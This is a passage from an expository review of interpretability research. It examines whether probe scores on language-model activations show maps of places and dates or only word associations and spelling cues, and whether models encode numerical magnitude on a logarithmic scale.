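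### Word vectors on the same names

Barenholtz ran that check in a 2026 preprint. He used two of the six datasets, world places and historical figures, and kept the original split and the ridge regression. He replaced Llama-2's activations with published static word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. Each name's vector was the plain average of its words' vectors, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" was halfway between those for "Caspian" and "sea".

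| Input to the probe | World places, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, as published | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The comparison doesn't use quite the same names for both methods, because static vectors exist only for names with at least one word in the vocabulary, which is 85 to 92% of the places and 97 to 98% of the people. When Barenholtz scored Llama-2 and GloVe on the same held-out names, Llama-2 still led by 0.28 to 0.41 in R². On these data, then, large models do better, which Marcus doubted, but methods that need much less computation achieve a good part of the same accuracy, as he claimed.

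Llama-2's lead over the static vectors comes mostly from its layers. Averaging the model's input vectors over all the tokens of a name, before the first layer runs, gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the static vectors. The scores rise to 0.88 and 0.78 when the layers process the name.

To see what a probe on word vectors might be using, Barenholtz took nearly 16,000 frequent words, excluding country names and other geographic terms. He measured how similar each word's GloVe vector was to that of every place name and correlated the similarities with longitude. Names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while those further west were more similar to words like "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", which belong to American universities and cities. A probe can therefore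 predict longitude partly from people's tendency to use British spelling when writing about places outside the Americas. For latitude, the words associated with southern places included "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". Those associated with northern places included "theorem" and "xerox", which he doesn't try to interpret.

The strongest of these correlations were about 0.45, and they were the most extreme out of thousands, so the lists only illustrate what information is available to the probe. Removing a group of words from the vectors is a better test of what the probe depends on. Barenholtz removed the directions that country names span, about 20 of the 300 dimensions, and refitted the probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, compared with a fall of 0.032 when random sets of similar words were removed. Removing "north", "south" and other words for direction lowered R² no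 more than removing random words did. Country names matter, but most of the signal remains without them, so it must be spread over many kinds of words.

### Vectors for an identified place or person

Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a name, because it gives every Springfield the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article by predicting the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are also static, since no network processes the name, but they distinguish one Springfield from another. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and the table compares all the methods on those items alone.

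| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is within the margin of error, though Llama-2's median error is 25 years smaller. This is the strongest result against the coordinate view, because it means that fixed associations with each person are enough for a good probe score on historical figures. For places, Llama-2 does clearly better. Its R² is about 0.11 higher, and its median error is about 760 km, compared with about 2,450 km for the entity vectors.

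Pythia-2.8B's median error on places is less than half that of the entity vectors, although Barenholtz describes the two as matching and their R² values do match. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia must place most names fairly well and some very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most of them. The two probes' outputs are therefore far from equal in how well they preserve distances.

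Barenholtz also notes that the comparison is not fair. Each entity vector already stands for a specific entity, such as one particular Springfield, whereas a language model must infer which one is meant from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place names. He calls the result an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once the right place or person is known.

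Language models do much of this identification in their early layers. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how cleanly activations separate different things with the same name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. For Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, well above static fastText vectors. The models in that study read each name in a full sentence, which makes identification easier, while the place and time probes use the name alone. Even so, part of the rise in probe scores over the first layers could come from the model identifying which place or person a name refers to. Position might be only one of the things the model associates with that place or person.

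Probes on static vectors and on Llama-2's activations can score similarly for different reasons, so Barenholtz checked whether they use the same information. He predicted each activation from the name's static vector, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, and R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions had almost no effect. So most of the information the Llama-2 probe uses overlaps with word associations, but the overlap could be as simple as the country or century, which both kinds of vector contain.

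### How much the spelling of a name gives away

Besides word associations, the spelling of a name can give easy clues to its location. "Novosibirsk" looks Russian and "Guadalajara" looks Spanish, and a formula can capture such patterns from letters alone, without any information about how people use the names. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg proposes a general way to allow for such clues by placing each probe score between two reference points.

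Let $T$ be the quantity to predict, $I$ the full input that the model receives, and $O$ some restricted part or simple description of it. The floor is the share of the variance of $T$ that the best possible predictor could account for from $O$ alone, and the ceiling is the share it could account for from $I$:

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

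The gap between them is the headroom, which is the range in which a probe can show anything beyond $O$. Garg then expresses the probe's score as a share of the headroom:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For the space and time datasets, $O$ is the number of times each sequence of two to four characters occurs in the name. "Lyon" contains "Ly", "yo", "on", "Lyo", "yon" and "Lyon". Garg fitted several kinds of regression to these counts, chose the best on validation data and scored it on the original test names. The result for world places was 0.61. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88, and he set the ceiling to 1, so

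$$U = \frac{0.88 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.70$$

The probe recovers about 70% of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the 7B probe scores 0.22, so U is (0.22 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about −0.17. The 70B probe scores 0.36, so U is 0.04.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | U, Llama-2-7B | U, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
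| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

How well this view fits depends heavily on the dataset. For New York City, the smaller model's probe does worse than a count of letters and the larger model's does no better than one, probably because many of the names contain a borough or a street number. This removes the support for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. The view fits art and entertainment less well. The 7B model's raw score there is nearly the same as for historical figures, but titles reveal so little about their dates that the probe recovers 75% of the headroom instead of 46%. The letter count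 may score low partly because the data is split by creator, and spelling patterns from one singer's titles help little in dating another's.

Spelling alone reaches 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for year of death, slightly more than Barenholtz got from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText on all the names they cover. Word averages do somewhat better on the names that have an entity vector, but those names are easier for every method. The comparison is inexact because the two studies scored somewhat different sets of names, and Garg could pick nonlinear regressions where Barenholtz used only linear ones. Still, letters alone can give scores of 0.5 to 0.6 with no training text, so word-vector scores in that range tell us little about word associations in particular. The entity vectors, at 0.79 and 0.80, are well above the spelling floor and are better evidence.

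Garg's definition of the floor differs from the number he computes. Character counts nearly always identify the name, so the best possible predictor from $O$ would do as well as the best possible predictor from $I$, and the definition would leave almost no headroom, as Garg recognises. In practice, he measures how much a regression can learn from spelling using only the probe's own training names, and the headroom is what the model adds through its training or its computation. A better regression could raise the floor and so lower U. Garg also sets the ceiling to 1, but the true ceiling may be lower, which would make a positive U higher. He therefore treats these values as approximate.

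The choice of $O$ matters much more than either of these. A spelling floor tests whether a probe does more than recognise the look of a name, but not whether it does more than recognise the country. Barenholtz's predictor that uses only each place's true country scores 0.96 for latitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe. This isn't a floor in Garg's sense, because the country isn't written in the input, but it means that a U of 0.70 for world places is compatible with a model that encodes countries imperfectly and no finer detail of location.

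### Adding the baseline to the probe

The activations for New York City may still hold added information about the place, even though U is −0.17. By the last token of a name, a model may have dropped some details of the spelling while adding other information about the place. Comparing a probe on the letters with a probe on the activations gives a single result that reflects both the loss and the gain.

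Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe this problem for parts of speech. A representation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so this representation would score below a list of words with their usual parts of speech, even though it contains the information the list lacks. To solve this, they fit one probe to the baseline $B$ and the activation $H$ together and another to $B$ alone, and subtract the second score from the first.

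They base this on usable information, meaning the information that a particular family of formulas can extract. Mutual information, the more familiar measure, allows any formula. A name like "Reykjavik" already determines a latitude, so by that measure no activation could add information about latitude beyond what the name provides. But a model can make the latitude easier to extract, and a measure limited to linear formulas can reflect that.

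Hewitt and colleagues worked with categories and scored their probes by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Garg works out what the method becomes for a continuous target. Let the probe predict a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½. Its logarithmic loss is then the squared error plus a constant, and the information that $H$ adds to $B$, as a share of the variance of $T$, is

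$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{B} - \text{MSE}_{B,H}}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = R^2_{B,H} - R^2_{B}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error. So for latitude or year of death, conditional probing measures the gain in R² from adding the activations to the baseline.

Barenholtz's figures allow an estimate of this gain. Adding static vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so a probe on both scores about 0.88 for latitude and longitude and 0.78 for year of death. GloVe alone scores 0.47 for latitude, 0.53 for longitude and 0.50 for year of death. The activations therefore add about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.28, almost the same as the differences between the scores for activations alone and GloVe alone. The activations seem to keep nearly all the useful information in the word vectors, and they contain much more.

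This rules out the simplest version of the association view, in which the probe uses only the average associations of the words in a name. It doesn't rule out richer associations, such as those in the entity vectors, or better information about which country a name belongs to. One could test for the latter by using the country itself as the baseline. But the country already accounts for 96% or more of the variance in coordinates, so a probe could improve on that baseline by at most 0.04, and ordering every town in France perfectly would barely change its score.

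The gain is also hard to compare between datasets because it depends on how much was left to explain. Garg shows this with small transformers trained on a statistical task. When he made their inputs less informative, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but there was also less left to explain. As a share of what was left, the gain stayed at 0.95, so the fall doesn't show that the representation got worse.

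### Controls with random labels

A third kind of check is whthe probe finds structure in a representation or just memorises the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The representation can't contain these tags, so a probe can only succeed by learning them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

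The method relies on words that appear in both the training and test data. A probe can't predict the random tag of a word that was absent from training, so apart from lucky guesses, its control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that appeared in training. In the place and time datasets, each name occurs only once, so every held-out name is new. If each city had a random latitude, a probe would score about zero on the held-out cities however much it had memorised, and any positive score on the real latitudes would look selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most frequent tag for words it hasn't seen. With a continuous target, its guess would be the mean.

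Liétard and colleagues adapted the idea to regression. They shuffled the coordinates among the cities ten times, fitted a probe each time, and calculated how much smaller the real error was than the average error on shuffled data:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

For Word2Vec with the linear probe, this is 1 − 3,447/6,870, or about 0.50. BERT-large scored 0.56 and GPT-2 0.36. All of the models pass, and so does Word2Vec. Shuffling shows that the vectors contain something related to location and that the probe isn't fitting noise. It can't show whether the vectors encode a map or a list of countries, because shuffling destroys both.

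High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than people sometimes claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But a representation that encoded only which country each place is in would also be highly selective for latitude on a random split, even though it would contain information about latitude only to the extent that a place's country predicts it.

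A control can still address the problem if it shuffles labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different subject. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which shows how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they must use something besides position.

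For geography, the first control would give each country a random latitude, and the second would shuffle the true latitudes among the places in each country. If a probe did as well on random country latitudes as on real ones, it would need only the country. The second control would need a score such as the correlation within each country, because differences between countries would dominate overall R².

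### Whether associations can amount to a map

Defenders of the coordinate view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still disagree with the conclusion. A language model learns only from text, so whatever it encodes about Lisbon's location must come from how people write about Lisbon. The information starts out as word associations, but the model may not store it in that form. Liétard and colleagues made the same point before the dispute began, when they conjectured that a model could distil thousands of co-occurrences into a fairly fine-grained map.

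This reply is right about the source of the information. Researchers have long known how to turn a table of similarities into a layout of points, and Gurnee and Tegmark mention earlier studies that did so with cities. Whether the layout is a map depends on what determines the similarities. If names grow steadily less similar as the distance between the places increases, the vectors already form something like a map, and the probe can be reading both associations and positions. If similarity depends mostly on being in the same country, the vectors form clusters, and the regression assigns each cluster its location.

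But if fixed associations can count as a representation of geography, a high probe score can't settle whether models learn superficial statistics or something more coherent, which is the question Gurnee and Tegmark set out to answer. Word2Vec would also have had a rough world model in 2013. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy and success on held-out names can't show that language models have world models, though he doesn't claim that they lack them. He says Llama-2's lead could come from richer associations or from something different in kind. He thinks richer associations would explain most of it, because the lead lies mainly in choosing the right country or century, and no input he tested worked well for ordering items within those groups or predicting continents left out of training.

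The case for associations is strongest for year of death, where static entity vectors equal Llama-2-7B in R², and for New York City, where spelling is enough. It is weaker for world places, because no static vector comes close to a median error of 760 km. For release dates, a baseline using only spelling scores low and nobody appears to have tried static vectors, so those scores are the hardest to attribute to names. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and larger models may contain more than he found.

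He suggests testing cases in which the facts and the words disagree, such as a place described as being somewhere its name and neighbours would not suggest. Suppose a passage says that a town with a Japanese-sounding name is in the Peruvian Andes. A probe that relies on the name should put the town in Asia, and one that relies on the model's representation of its location should put it in South America. But the word "Peruvian" could also lead a probe to South America, so the passage would have to give the location indirectly, perhaps as a day's drive inland from Lima.

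## The view that models keep magnitude on a logarithmic scale

The dispute over place names and dates is partly about whether probes find positions at all. For numbers, most researchers accept that activations contain information about size but disagree about its scale. On the logarithmic view, the distance between the activations for two numbers depends on the ratio of the numbers, not their difference.

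### Weber's law and what a logarithm keeps

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to sensations. Ernst Weber reported in 1834 that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size $S$ of the stimulus:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k$$

The constant $k$ is the Weber fraction. If $k$ is 0.20, someone who can only just tell 10 grams from 12 can only just tell 100 from 120. Gustav Fechner later assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation $\Psi$. This makes a small change in sensation proportional to $dS/S$, and adding up the changes gives $\Psi = c \ln(S/S_0)$, where $S_0$ is the weakest stimulus a person notices. According to *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022), this law holds at least approximately for the loudness and pitch of tones and the lengths of lines.

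Four numbers show what such a scale keeps and what it loses.

| Number | 10 | 20 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

A logarithmic scale preserves the order of numbers but not the intervals between them. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 110 are both 10, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale the first is 0.30 and the second is 0.04, about seven times smaller. If the logarithm were exact, raising 10 to that power would still recover the number. But a fixed error in the logarithm becomes a proportional error in the number. An error of 0.01 changes the number by 2.3%, which is 0.2 at 10 and 23 at 1,000.

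A language model has no sense organs, so the reason for expecting a logarithm must lie elsewhere. The usual one is efficient coding. Suppose a system can distinguish only a fixed number of levels. It conveys the most information if it uses every level equally often, so the levels should lie close together where values are common and far apart where they are rare. If $p(n)$ is how often the number $n$ occurs and $f(n)$ is its place on the internal scale, the slope of $f$ should be proportional to $p$. When frequency falls off as $1/n$,

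$$f'(n) \propto \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(n) \propto \ln n$$

Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a public collection of web pages and found that frequency falls off as $n^{-0.77}$. He considers this close enough for roughly logarithmic compression, citing neuroscience work in which any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 produces it. Putting 0.77 into the formula above gives $f(n) \propto n^{0.23}$. On that scale, the interval from 100 to 1,000 is 2.8 times as long as the interval from 1 to 10. The two are equal on a logarithmic scale, and the ratio is 100 on a linear one. The measured frequencies therefore imply strong compression, though not exactly a logarithm. The argument also assumes limited precision, and nobody has shown what would limit precision in a model with thousands of dimensions.

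### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open models keep magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They chose groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. For each number, they gave the model a few examples of the form "a=a", followed by the number and an equals sign. They saved the activation at that last equals sign and reduced it to a single value in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the true numbers. Partial least squares (PLS), a kind of linear probe, finds the direction that varies most closely with the true numbers.

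They then measured $\beta$, the ratio of each gap between the groups' average positions to the gap before it. A linear scale gives $\beta = 10$, a logarithmic scale gives 1, and anything below 1 is more compressed than a logarithm. As a control, they used random strings of letters matched in length to the tokenised numbers.

| Model | Numbers, principal component | Numbers, PLS | Letters, principal component |
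|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.47 |

The first column supports the logarithmic view fairly well. Five of the six models also put the numbers nearly in order, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.93. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation is only 0.41, so its $\beta$ means little. The spacing is less compressed with PLS. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute this to fitting PLS to the true numbers, which pulls its outputs towards even spacing. They conclude that a linear probe can hide compression that exists in the activations.

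The control is less reassuring than they suggest. In Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings also lie nearly in order of length (Spearman 0.89) and are compressed, in Pythia's case by the same amount as the numbers. Length is a serious rival explanation because the number of digits is a rounded logarithm. A model that represented only the number of digits would score almost exactly 1 on this test, since the average number of digits rises by one from each group to the next.

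All the probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) predict the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw values cover too wide a range for a stable fit. The paper gave Llama-2 and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, and fitted ridge regressions to the activations. "Linearly" means that a small neural network did no better than a linear formula at predicting that logarithm, so the title does not contradict the logarithmic view, although it appears to. Cacioli wrongly reports that the paper found linear target functions to predict probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones, a comparison it did not make. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes these probes correctly. It also tried linear and logarithmic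 formulas on the numbers 0 to 999, and a wave-like code recovered the exact values better than either.

So the two studies hardly conflict. If anything, Zhu and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover a number's logarithm, as the logarithmic view predicts. They obtained high R² at every layer, but digit count could explain nearly all of this. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a predictor given only the number of digits reaches an R² of 0.99 on the logarithmic target. At Llama-2-7B's first layer, the probe's outputs form flat bands, one for each length.

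By layer 10 the bands had disappeared and the outputs were close to the true values. The probes also did consistently better on the actual numbers than on random numbers of the same length, so they must use more than the number of digits. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true value.

### Comparing distances without fitting a probe

Cacioli's 2026 preprint makes the strongest case for the logarithm. He published his hypotheses and tests before collecting data, and used two models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The stimuli came from three domains:

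- 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000: every number from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000;
- 19 durations from one second to one year;
- 14 lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

The durations and lengths were in everyday mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". Each item appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged the five activations at every layer. He then applied representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares sets of distances. The 26 numbers form 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs, and he measured the distance between the two activations in each pair. The score is the Spearman correlation between these 325 distances and the distances that a theory predicts. For the four numbers above, the predictions would be as follows.

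| Pair | Linear distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 and 100 | 80 | 0.70 |
| 20 and 110 | 90 | 0.74 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 110 | 100 | 1.04 |

The theories rank most of these pairs alike, so a model with a perfectly logarithmic layout would also score well on the linear list. The important result is therefore which score is higher. Each number appears in 25 pairs, so the distances aren't independent and an ordinary significance test doesn't work. Cacioli instead shuffled the labels of the numbers 10,000 times and checked how often a shuffled list scored as well as the real one.

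He also fitted three formulas to the measured distances $d$:

$$d = a + b\,|n_1 - n_2|, \qquad d = a + b\,|\log n_1 - \log n_2|, \qquad d = a + b\,|n_1^{\gamma} - n_2^{\gamma}|$$

The third formula equals the linear one at $\gamma = 1$ and approaches the logarithmic one as $\gamma$ approaches 0.

At Llama's best layers for numbers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 for linear ones. The logarithmic formula accounted for 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, and the linear formula for 14 to 32%. In both Llama and Mistral, logarithmic distances fitted better than linear ones in all three domains, at all 16 layers in the second half of the network. For durations, the power formula fitted best at nine of Llama's layers and four of Mistral's. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, added later, gave the same ordering with a looser fit. Llama-3-8B was at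 least as logarithmic before instruction training as after it, so the layout comes from learning to predict text.

This is much better evidence than a probe score, because nothing was trained to map the activations to the true numbers. It also partly addresses the concern that the length of the numbers explains the pattern. In Llama-3, 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens, so token count can't explain it. When Cacioli used both the logarithm and the number of digits to predict the distances, the logarithm accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance by itself and digit count for 8 to 15%. Nouns as frequent as the numbers showed no such pattern, and their distances followed meaning.

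The result doesn't show that the scale is specifically logarithmic, though. As Cacioli says, any smooth compression of magnitude would give similar rank correlations. The fitted $\gamma$ was 0.01 in all three instruction-trained models, which suggests that the fit may have reached a lower limit. Nearly all the numbers above ten are also round, and the set has no pairs like 100 and 110. Cacioli didn't search for wave-like codes such as those described in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), so they remain possible too. He had planned to do so only if his three formulas fitted badly, and they didn't.

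For durations and lengths, a simpler explanation is again group membership, with units as the groups instead of countries. Cacioli found that expressions for different amounts in the same unit were more alike than expressions for the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". People measure short times in seconds and long ones in days, so if the model merely clusters expressions by unit and puts "seconds" nearer to "minutes" than to "days", the distances will look logarithmic.

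Models can also be asked directly how similar two numbers are. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) compared such ratings with several measures of distance. Logarithmic distance predicted the ratings better than plain difference did, but so did the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other, a measure unrelated to size.

### Can a logarithmic code look linear?

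Cacioli reconciles his result with the one he attributes to Zhu and colleagues by arguing that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can still succeed. AlQuabeh and colleagues had made the same argument about studies that cover a narrow range of numbers. If an activation contained only the exact logarithm of a number, the R² of a linear probe predicting the number itself would depend on the range.

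| Numbers, spread evenly | R² of the linear probe |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 10 digits, equally many of each length | 0.30 |

Over a range where the largest number is twice the smallest, a linear probe can't distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one in practice. From 1 to 1,000, its fit would be noticeably imperfect, though an R² of 0.76 could still be mistaken for evidence of a linear code. Over the range that Zhu and colleagues used, it would fail. The reconciliation therefore can't explain their success, but it doesn't need to, because they trained their probes to predict logarithms.

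Real activations contain far more than a number's logarithm, so a probe could also use other features, such as individual digits, and beat these figures. Cacioli's probes can't test his reconciliation, because with 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions they would fit either target perfectly. A fair test would train probes for both targets on the same large set of numbers, covering several orders of magnitude, and score them on held-out numbers of each size.

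### Behaviour and interventions

If models compare quantities on a logarithmic scale, they should make more mistakes when the ratio between two quantities is close to 1, whatever the difference. Cacioli asked which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stands for the larger quantity. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. He estimated its Weber fraction at 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the uncertainty is large (0.04 to 0.36). The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the raw scores, because someone who needs a 20% difference to tell two quantities apart should do little better than guess when they differ by 5%. Some of Llama's mistakes probably come from misreading the expressions rather than confusing their sizes.

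Qwen's errors also followed the ratio. Mistral's followed the absolute difference more closely, although its activations were just as logarithmic. On plain digits Mistral scored 50%, always favouring one answer position, and Cacioli concludes that the model lacks a working connection between its representation of magnitude and its answers. But in his intervention experiment, which also used pairs of digits, both models got at least 97% right before he intervened. The 50% score may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

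Llama and Mistral compared durations and lengths at chance, between 47 and 50%, even though the logarithmic pattern was about as strong as for numbers. Cacioli concludes that having this geometry doesn't guarantee that a model can compare magnitudes. But the test mixed units, which weakens his conclusion, since a model has to convert them before it can compare. Given the result of his unit check, his published plan called for repeating the test in a single unit, but he left that for later work.

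Cacioli tested whether the model uses the magnitude direction when it compares numbers. He fitted a probe for the logarithm of the number, pushed activations along the probe's direction at four strengths, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed, using ten random directions as a comparison. The planned test used pairs of digits and found no reliable effect, perhaps because the models were already almost always right. He then used the harder expressions. At Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern is fairly weak, the push changed the probability by 0.028 on average, four times as much as a random direction did, and stronger pushes had more effect. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the magnitude direction had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one.

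This mismatch is a reason not to choose a layer by how tidy its geometry looks, but it is weaker evidence that late layers don't use magnitude. The preprint gives the layer 23 effect as 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text, and only 0.011 agrees with the ratio of 1.2. If 0.011 is correct, the effect at layer 5 is less than three times as large as the effect at layer 23. The direction is also somewhat arbitrary, because many directions fit 26 numbers perfectly. Cacioli checked that the main axis of variation follows the logarithm, with a correlation above 0.80, but the model might still read magnitude from another direction or in a nonlinear way.

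Zhu and colleagues got a larger effect by a similar method. They added the probe's direction to Mistral-7B's activations while it computed a sum. Over layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger 73% of the time. For 2,936 + 3,519, the altered model answered 12,515 instead of 6,455. The direction therefore affects the size of the answer, but it doesn't give precise control over it. When they tried to raise the probed value by a chosen amount, the model still gave the original answer.

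### How the layout changes with the task

Cacioli's carrier sentences only mention a number, while Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences that use the number to express quantity, comparison, arithmetic, counting order, or whether it is odd or prime. They ran these through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics, and looked for three patterns known from human experiments. In the distance effect, numbers become less similar as the difference between them grows. In the ratio effect, they become less similar as the ratio grows. In the size effect, 8 and 9 are more similar than 1 and 2, although both pairs differ by one.

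The distance and ratio effects held almost perfectly for quantity, comparison, arithmetic and counting order. The size effect was stable in BERT, but in the mathematical Qwen model it appeared only for "greater than" and "the number after", and not for "smaller than" and "the number before". This inconsistency matters more than Hu and colleagues suggest, because the size effect is the only one of the three that requires a compressed scale. Evenly spaced numbers would also show a distance effect, and over such a short range ratio and difference largely vary together.

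The directions also change between tasks. In the mathematical Qwen, the main directions of variation for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. But after a suitable linear transformation, the layouts for most pairs of tasks correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. The model seems to keep the relations between the numbers while moving their arrangement to a different part of the space. A probe fitted to numbers in sums could therefore fail on numbers in comparisons, even if both layouts preserved magnitude equally well.

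### Calendar years around a reference date

An ordinary logarithm barely changes the relative spacing of calendar years, because 2000 is only a third larger than 1500. Compression makes more sense if one counts back from the present. The years 2015, 2005, 1925 and 1915 are 10, 20, 100 and 110 years before 2025, so on a logarithmic scale the first two would be 0.30 apart and the last two 0.04, as in the example of the four numbers.

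Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, tested this by asking 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of a reference year $R$, the distance they had in mind is

$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big|$$

With $R$ fixed at 2025, this predicted the ratings of most models better than an ordinary logarithm or the number of characters that differ. Larger models showed the pattern more clearly. To estimate the reference year from the ratings, Li and colleagues looked for the stretch of years that a model separates most sharply. The result was clear for five models and ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

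As a control, they asked about the same values as numbers instead of years, and an ordinary logarithm then fitted most models best. They consider this consistent with earlier evidence that models treat numbers logarithmically. But a logarithm is almost a straight line from 1525 to 2524, and they didn't test plain differences, so the control result shows little about compression. The contrast between years and numbers is more informative, because it means the reference date doesn't come from the digits alone.

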